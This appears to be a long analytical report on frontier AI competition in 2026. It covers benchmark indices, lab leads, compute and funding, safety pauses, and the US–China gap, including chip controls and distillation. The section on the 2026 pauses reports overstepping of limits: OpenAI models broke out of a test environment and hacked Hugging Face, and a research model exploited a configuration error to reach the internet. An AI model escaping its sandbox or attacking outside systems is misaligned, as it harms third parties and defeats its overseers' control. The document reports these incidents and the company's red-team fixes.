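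Some models lose points by refusing to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic use safety filters that block certain requests in cybersecurity and biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably why Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads GDPx in biology. They also publish a ranking without the affected subjects and consider both rankings defensible, since a refusal makes a model less useful but not less capable.

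The indices can differ even on whether a company has made progress. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis index in September. Lee puts it four points ahead on the ECI, a gain equal to more than three months of progress at the recent pace. The ECI includes FrontierMath, and Astra improved most in mathematics.

Another approach is to let users vote. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and turns their choices into chess-style ratings. In July, the top ten models were within about 30 points of one another, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). By the usual formula for such ratings, a 30-point advantage means people prefer the higher-rated model's answer 54% of the time. People also vote for answers they like, whether or not those answers are correct.

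Scores from different versions of an index cannot be compared. GPT-6 Astra had 61 points on the Artificial Analysis index on 3 September. By early November it had 57, according to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*, because Artificial Analysis had switched to a new set of tests. Fable 5.1 had 66 in September, one point more than its stronger successor has on the new tests. In January 2026, the firm replaced three tests that had become too easy, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

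### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the top model changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Leads should be this short when progress is steady and several laboratories are close together. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about two points in seven weeks, and GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by about two points in September. A laboratory that releases a new model every few months will often take first place simply because its model is the newest.

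The count of 17 makes the competition look more volatile than it is, because a company sometimes beats its own record. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1-mini is followed by OpenAI's o1. OpenAI therefore led for six and a half months, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. Google's lead lasted 16 days, until OpenAI's o3 scored 2.4 points higher. The 90% intervals of the two scores overlap, however, so Google may not have lost the lead.

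The competition was just as close in the autumn of 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index at the end of October, and Fable 5.2 overtook it less than two weeks later.

### Unreleased models

A laboratory can lead for months before public rankings show it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. During that time, OpenAI had a much better model than any the public could use.

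Anthropic has the strongest public evidence of progress in unreleased models. The three Anthropic models in METR's assessment stayed on the steeper trend, and Fable 5.2 may be one of them. OpenAI also had unreleased research models in the autumn, including GPT-6.1 Astra, but no outsider has published a similar assessment of them or of the internal models at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Anthropic therefore appears to lead in unreleased models partly because it let METR assess them.

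OpenAI says its own models also speed up its research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI defines "High" as comparable to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. Outsiders have not measured how much the models speed up OpenAI's research.

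### Compute, money and research bets

For running experiments and serving customers, a company's total compute matters more than its largest site. Google probably has the most total compute, given the large TPU shipments mentioned earlier, but it doesn't use all of those chips itself. In October 2025, Anthropic, one of its main competitors, agreed to use up to a million TPUs.

| Laboratory | Large site, capacity in H100s | Main source of money | Research bet |
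|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle: 700,000 | AI customers and investors | Coding, and models that help with AI research |
| OpenAI | Abilene: 1,000,000, as planned for November 2026 | AI customers and investors | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | Many sites with its own chips | Google's advertising and cloud business | Half scaling and half new ideas, including world models |
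| Meta | Hyperion: 3,700,000, as planned for January 2028 | Advertising | "Personal superintelligence" for its users |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2: 1,500,000 | SpaceX and investors | Very large training runs |

Google and Meta have far more total revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 Google's parent company took in about $350 billion and Meta about $165 billion, mostly from advertising. They can pay for years of AI research that earns nothing, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, at least twice Anthropic's.

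That order is a poor guide to 2026 because Anthropic has since grown very quickly. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic aimed to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, according to Heute. The $100 billion would pay for almost three sites like New Carlisle.

Software developers' choices also favour Anthropic. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a service that gives developers access to models from many suppliers. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for just over 14% of spending on the service, more than any other model, and the four most widely used paid models all came from Anthropic. Vercel's customers are mostly programmers, though, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

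The five companies' research overlaps more than it appears to in the table, since all of them use reinforcement learning and large pre-training runs. Google is pursuing the widest range of approaches, so it is probably the best placed of the five if the next jump comes from world models or a new architecture.

### Who made the earlier jumps

Earlier jumps give some idea of how long a company can profit from an invention. Each row lists an early follower that used the method on a serious scale.

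| Advance | Originator | Early follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Large-scale pre-training | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 15 months |
| Compute-optimal training | DeepMind's Chinchilla, March 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

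Google published the Transformer in full and used it well at first. Its BERT model (October 2018) was excellent at classifying text and answering questions about it. OpenAI used the same design to generate text, built much larger models, and led in text generation by 2019. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google had strong language models but no comparable product on the market.

OpenAI's lead in large-scale pre-training lasted because it made a second large investment before others had caught up with the first. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the first models to follow it matched its size without clearly outperforming it. Google's PaLM (April 2022) was stronger, but OpenAI had already begun work on GPT-4, which kept it ahead until early 2024.

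DeepMind gained the least from its discovery that a smaller model could beat a larger one if it trained on more text. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Anyone could apply the result to their next training run without secret equipment. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, as many as Chinchilla. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla to the public, and OpenAI led the next generation of models.

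Followers were much faster with reasoning models. DeepSeek offered a preview of R1 ten weeks after o1-preview came out and released the full model a little over four months after o1-preview. R1 scores about three points below o1 on the ECI, at 139.7 against 142.7, though many people said it matched o1. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and kept the training method secret, but it had announced that large-scale reinforcement learning worked, which was probably the most valuable information.

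The short delay does not necessarily mean that all inventions now spread faster. To copy GPT-3, a company needed an expensive new pre-training run, whereas DeepSeek already had V3 and needed little extra compute to turn it into R1. A jump that needs a gigawatt data centre would take longer to copy than one that needs a clever training program.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and who counts as the originator is partly a matter of judgment. For example, Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and OpenAI later turned that into a training method. Still, the inventor's head start in each case lasted from months to a year or two, and only OpenAI was still clearly ahead when the first followers arrived.

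### What could make a lead last

A company needs far more compute than its competitors to stay well ahead through compute alone. At nine index points per tenfold increase in compute, training with twice as much as a competitor adds 2.7 points, or about ten weeks of progress. Staying a year ahead would take roughly 36 times as much. This helps explain why xAI could train the largest known model in 2025 without taking a lasting lead.

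Private methods could matter more. Mertens and colleagues found that compute efficiency differed by up to 61× between developers, which would be worth 16 points on the same conversion, or more than a year of progress. But they found almost as much variation between models from the same company, so a laboratory probably doesn't have a secret method that it can apply to every model.

User data could also help a leading laboratory stay ahead, if its models learned from users' work. Users currently switch models quickly. Vercel estimates that use of a new model peaks within four weeks and has a half-life of about six weeks. However, the popularity of four different Claude models suggests that many developers switch to a newer model from the same company.

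An internal model that speeds up research is the advantage that could grow without limit. Suppose Anthropic improves at 27 index points a year, the pace METR's estimate implies, and a competitor that starts level with it improves at 14. After a year, the competitor is 13 points behind and needs another 11 months to reach the level Anthropic has already reached. Past leads never compounded like this, because a better chatbot did little to help its makers build the next one.

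The gap may be smaller than expected for two reasons. OpenAI is using its own models in the same way and may be accelerating too. Anthropic also sells much of its advantage, since any laboratory that can buy access to a model like Fable 5.2 can use it to write research code. Anthropic's remaining advantage is the difference between its best internal model and the best one on the market, plus whatever it has learned about using these models. That difference would grow if companies held back their strongest models for longer.

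### How leads wear away

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, then founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues from the project. Jason Wei led Google's 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. He joined OpenAI the next year, worked on o1, and left for Meta in 2025.

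Meta is the best test of whether a company that has fallen behind can catch up by spending money. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, and that summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with very large pay packages. By September 2026, its best model matched GPT-6 Astra on the coding index. The recovery took less than a year and a half, but the new researchers were not the only cause, because Meta also had plenty of chips.

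Laboratories publish much less than they did in 2017, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show. Secrecy slows followers, but they can still see that something works once the product is on sale.

Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of a leading lab's model, which is called distillation. In early 2025, academic researchers collected 1,000 questions, with written reasoning generated by a Google model, and trained an open-weight model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model, s1, beat o1-preview on a difficult mathematics exam. Building a reasoning model from scratch would take more, because the open-weight model was already trained on a lot of mathematics. But the result shows that copying a skill can take little data and computing once someone else has developed it. Companies respond by hiding their models' reasoning or restricting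 access, but distillation from the final answers remains possible.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a company statement: "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling." Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued.

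OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October but that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

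The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At 14 index points a year, that is about one point of progress, or half of a typical lead. The longer delay to the largest run may have set progress back further.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably had a more visible effect. The company had planned to release the model in October but cancelled after internal safety tests. It kept releasing smaller models, including GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, but had no new flagship for eleven weeks, from GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google and Anthropic each took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in that time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have prevented this. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and still came second, so GPT-6.1 Astra would probably not have beaten Fable 5.2, though it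 might have beaten Gemini 4 Carbon.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. At the end of November, he delayed Anthropic's next pre-training run by at least six weeks. That is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of the ECI, so Anthropic could lose first place if its competitors keep going. They were still releasing new products in November, when Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The effect of Anthropic's delay won't be visible until 2027, when the models from the postponed run would have come out. It will be smaller if the company can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

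## The United States, China and other countries

The top-ranked laboratories are all American, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. In the autumn of 2026, observers estimated that China was two to nine months behind, and newspapers also reported a gap of only 3%. These figures come from different tests and different ways of measuring a gap, so they conflict less than they appear to.

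### How far Chinese models trail

On the ECI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have reached the same scores seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. A more recent Epoch AI comparison puts GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

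The same late-November article says the lag may grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to American chips and models, but this is a guess rather than a measurement. At the other extreme, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China is two to three months behind, or about one generation of models.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts convert scores into months in different ways. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, 154 in May and 158 in September, and a Chinese model scores 152 in September. The Chinese model is four months behind if an analyst compares it with the May model, which is slightly better, and eight months behind if the analyst compares it with the January model, which is slightly worse. A straight line through the American scores passes 152 in March, which makes the lag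 six months. The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting lines for this reason.

The same problem probably affects estimates of how far open-weight models lag closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six under a stricter rule. They also put the gap at eight index points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

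All of these estimates use released models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

### What the 3% gap measures

The 3% figure in China Daily comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores behind it. On LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, about 3% below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model.

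The same two scores look further apart if one counts the points each model missed. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's missed. The choice of test affects the gap even more. In late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones.

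Percentage differences between ECI scores mean almost nothing, because Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily. At 14 points a year, a lag of six and a half months is about eight points, or 5% of GPT-6 Astra's score of 166. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same gap would be 12%.

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) also reports a small gap, 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The change is hard to interpret because the newer figure is a percentage and the older ones are in percentage points.

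Measuring the lag in months avoids the zero-point problem, but the result depends on how fast the leader is improving. An eight-point gap equals almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, but less than four months at 27 points a year, the pace that METR's assessment implies for Anthropic. If American progress speeds up, China could therefore be fewer months behind without narrowing the gap in capability.

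### How much more compute America has

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from fivefold to sixteenfold, largely because they measure different things. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, writes that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity, but gives no source. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what they rent abroad.

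A national total includes chips that belong to smaller companies or do work unrelated to AI models. The AI Futures Project, which puts the national ratio at five, notes that both countries split their chips among many users. The ratio between leading laboratories can be much larger if America concentrates more of its chips in a few companies. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

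| American advantage | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|
| 4× | Company spending on AI chips in 2025 |
| 5× | All compute in each country |
| 7× | Compute capacity in each country (no source given) |
| 16× | Compute available to the top laboratories, including rented chips |
| 50× | AI computing power that each country manufactures |

The fourfold and fivefold figures come from the AI Futures Project, and the last comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk. The AI Futures Project also estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies spend four times as much and get 1.6 times as much compute per dollar, they buy 6.4 times as much compute, which is close to Wang's figure.

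Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the US share of the world's high-end compute at about 74%. China's share would be about 11% if the US has seven times as much compute as China, and under 5% if it has sixteen times as much. Both are consistent with the 74% figure, since other countries hold some of the rest.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

The US government introduced broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says they aim to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The US and Dutch governments also stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China the machines that make the most advanced chips. The US added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire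 Patton Boggs.

Memory is a major problem for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, 80,000 Hours reports, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, while Tom's Hardware gives 35 to 50 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Rubin. The Ascend also has half as much memory, which runs at about a fifth of the speed. Huawei would need around 20 chips to match one of Nvidia's, and connecting more chips makes training harder to coordinate.

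China therefore still relies on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Some sales are legal. In January 2026 the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing told its companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia cards designed for games and graphics, which perform just below the legal limit. Smugglers also supply chips, and in one case they replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

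Renting is Chinese companies' largest source of chips they can't legally buy. Until November 2026, they could still use these chips in data centres abroad, most often in Malaysia or Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet might have taken months.

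On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit also covers linked data centres that share work, and chips already in place if their owner starts renting them out in this way. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't an outright ban.

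The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In a hundred days at 40% of full speed, that many chips would do 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about three quarters of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 in 2024, but half a per cent of what xAI used for Grok 4. A Chinese laboratory could therefore still rent enough compute for experiments and small models, but not for a frontier training run.

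Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't appear before 2027. Nvidia had already told data-centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips.

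### How Chinese laboratories follow

ChinaTalk's December analysis compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. The laboratories learn which methods work before committing compute to them. They can buy training data and reinforcement learning tasks months after American laboratories do, at much lower prices. They also pick up ideas from publications, gossip and sometimes theft.

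Distillation is the channel with the best evidence. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes an Anthropic report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A later report accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted technique in the industry. That is true, but using Claude to train a competitor breaks Anthropic's terms of service.

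Distillation saves compute because a follower can learn from successful answers without the many failed attempts that reinforcement learning needs. It also needs little data. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models trained this way lose much of the original's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, while its distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

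ChinaTalk, building on IFP's work, estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow in these ways. IFP calculates from the past relation between compute and capability that a sixteenfold compute advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from evidence such as the R1 experiments, that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. That is half the lead, and half of a sixteenfold advantage on a logarithmic scale is fourfold, so 80,000 Hours compares distillation to having four times as many chips.

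The 13-month figure depends heavily on how much capability extra compute buys. At nine index points per tenfold increase, a sixteenfold advantage is worth 11 points, or about nine months of recent progress. It would be worth six months at six points per tenfold increase, and eleven months at eleven points. At nine points, a sevenfold advantage would be worth six and a half months, which would explain the whole observed lag without assuming any distillation. These estimates may be too low because they count only the benefit of larger training runs, and American laboratories also use their compute for experiments that lead to better methods.

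The estimate also assumes that Chinese laboratories don't find efficient methods faster than American ones. ChinaTalk defends this assumption by noting that American laboratories can run more experiments and probably have more of the best researchers. If the assumption is wrong, part of what looks like copying is China's own work. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a similar conclusion to ChinaTalk. Khan says in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation.

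New measures against distillation may show how much it has helped Chinese laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways around the measures. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding agents also have to show their actions, since they edit files and run tests on the user's computer, and Chinese laboratories can learn from those actions without seeing any reasoning. If the Chinese lag grows by several months in 2027, distillation was probably important, though tighter chip controls would also increase the lag.

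### What an American slowdown would do

ChinaTalk argues that if the United States slowed its AI development, China would be unlikely to keep going at the same speed and take the lead, because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. People who oppose a slowdown often assume that China would do so.

One ChinaTalk scenario limits what American laboratories can use, such as compute or AI systems for research. ChinaTalk thinks these limits would erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. The logarithmic returns to compute support this view. Halving every American laboratory's compute would delay progress by about ten weeks, although the delay would grow over time as research slowed.

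In the other scenario, American laboratories keep improving their models but release them later. Suppose Chinese laboratories gain six months of progress by following American laboratories, which then hold every model back for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to learn from. Their models would at first look closer to the public American models, because those would be older, but the true gap might not shrink.

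The argument works better for a modest slowdown than for a long stop. Chinese laboratories would close an eight-point gap in seven months if they kept gaining 14 points a year, or in 14 months at half that pace. Nobody knows which pace is realistic, because Chinese laboratories have had new American models to learn from throughout the period researchers have measured. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show how fast Chinese laboratories would improve without them.

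### China's own strengths

Chinese laboratories have also produced methods that others use. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the working data a model stores for each token, so long inputs take less memory. Its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, became a common starting point for other researchers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute for R1 as OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

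These inventions don't necessarily narrow the gap, because American companies can read the papers too. Some Chinese executives also worry about relying on imitation. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could bring ByteDance's models close to Claude but not past it. He reportedly also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

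China also has many more companies that can build strong models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. He argues that China would stay competitive even if one or two of them failed. But having so many companies is also a weakness while chips are scarce, because each one gets a smaller share.

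More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in America. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 such researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. Fewer new researchers may be arriving, however. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017.

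China has a clearer advantage in electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the US, which helps it run less efficient chips. But power is little use without chips, so Qian thinks the advantage won't matter much in the near term. It would matter a lot if Huawei could make good chips in large numbers. Wang used to expect China to win in the long run for this reason, but now thinks its chips will need at least another decade to become competitive.

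Open-weight models give China wide influence. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes this as a different theory of leadership, in which a country wins through wide adoption and constant improvement. A shortage of chips may be another reason Chinese companies release open-weight models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out that a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let other companies run its model for those customers.

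Popularity has not brought in much money. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Many users can't run the best open models themselves; Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 64 AI chips.

### Which country each driver favours

| Driver of the next jump | Who benefits most | Main reason |
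|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training runs | US | More and better chips |
| Better training data | US, slightly | A larger industry that sells expert data and training tasks |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | US | Both need a lot of compute, but distillation passes on some of the gain |
| Learning after release | Unclear | US companies have more paying customers, while Chinese open-weight models are widely used |
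| New architectures | Neither | Good ideas can come from either country and spread quickly |
| World models and robots | Possibly China | More factories and robots |
| AI-assisted research | US | The best internal models and the chips to run them |

America has a smaller advantage in data than in compute, because both countries' laboratories pre-train on largely the same web pages. Claims that Chinese state surveillance provides better data are weak, since raw surveillance records don't teach a model to write software or carry out research. Qian cites an estimate that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Post-training depends on specialised tasks, which Chinese companies are only beginning to produce on a large scale.

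Robotics is the driver most likely to help China. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, and its government has made AI in manufacturing a priority. Factories could provide the records of physical actions that world models lack. This advantage is still potential, because most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and produce little varied data.

AI-assisted research could widen the gap the most. Suppose the leading American laboratory gains 27 index points a year and Chinese laboratories start eight points behind. If they keep gaining 14 a year, they will be 21 points behind after a year. If they instead stay seven months behind because they learn more from better American models, the gap will grow to about 16 points. They could fall further behind if American companies stopped selling their best models.

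Chinese companies are also trying to use their AI models to help build better ones. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. But a laboratory with a sixteenth of a rival's compute can run far fewer automated researchers and experiments, even if its model is just as good.

### Europe and other countries

Europe's best-known independent developer, the French company Mistral, was well behind American and Chinese developers when it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored 134.9 on the ECI, about 12 points below OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already passed 134.9 with o1-mini eight months earlier, and DeepSeek had done so in January 2025. This comparison is a year and a half old, and the 90% interval for Mistral's score is wide, from 124.9 to 136.5.

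Europe matters more as a supplier and a source of researchers. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so Dutch export policy affects how soon China can produce competitive chips. Google DeepMind is based in London, which is why Epoch AI lists Gemini as both American and British. AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London could give Europe a leading position if world models or learning from experience produce the next jump, but they would probably need American chips and money to exploit it.

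Malaysia and Singapore have influence because they host many of the data centres that Chinese companies rent. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from the two countries fell by about 80%. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Countries without a frontier laboratory can download open-weight models that are a few months behind the best closed ones, but they need enough chips to run them.
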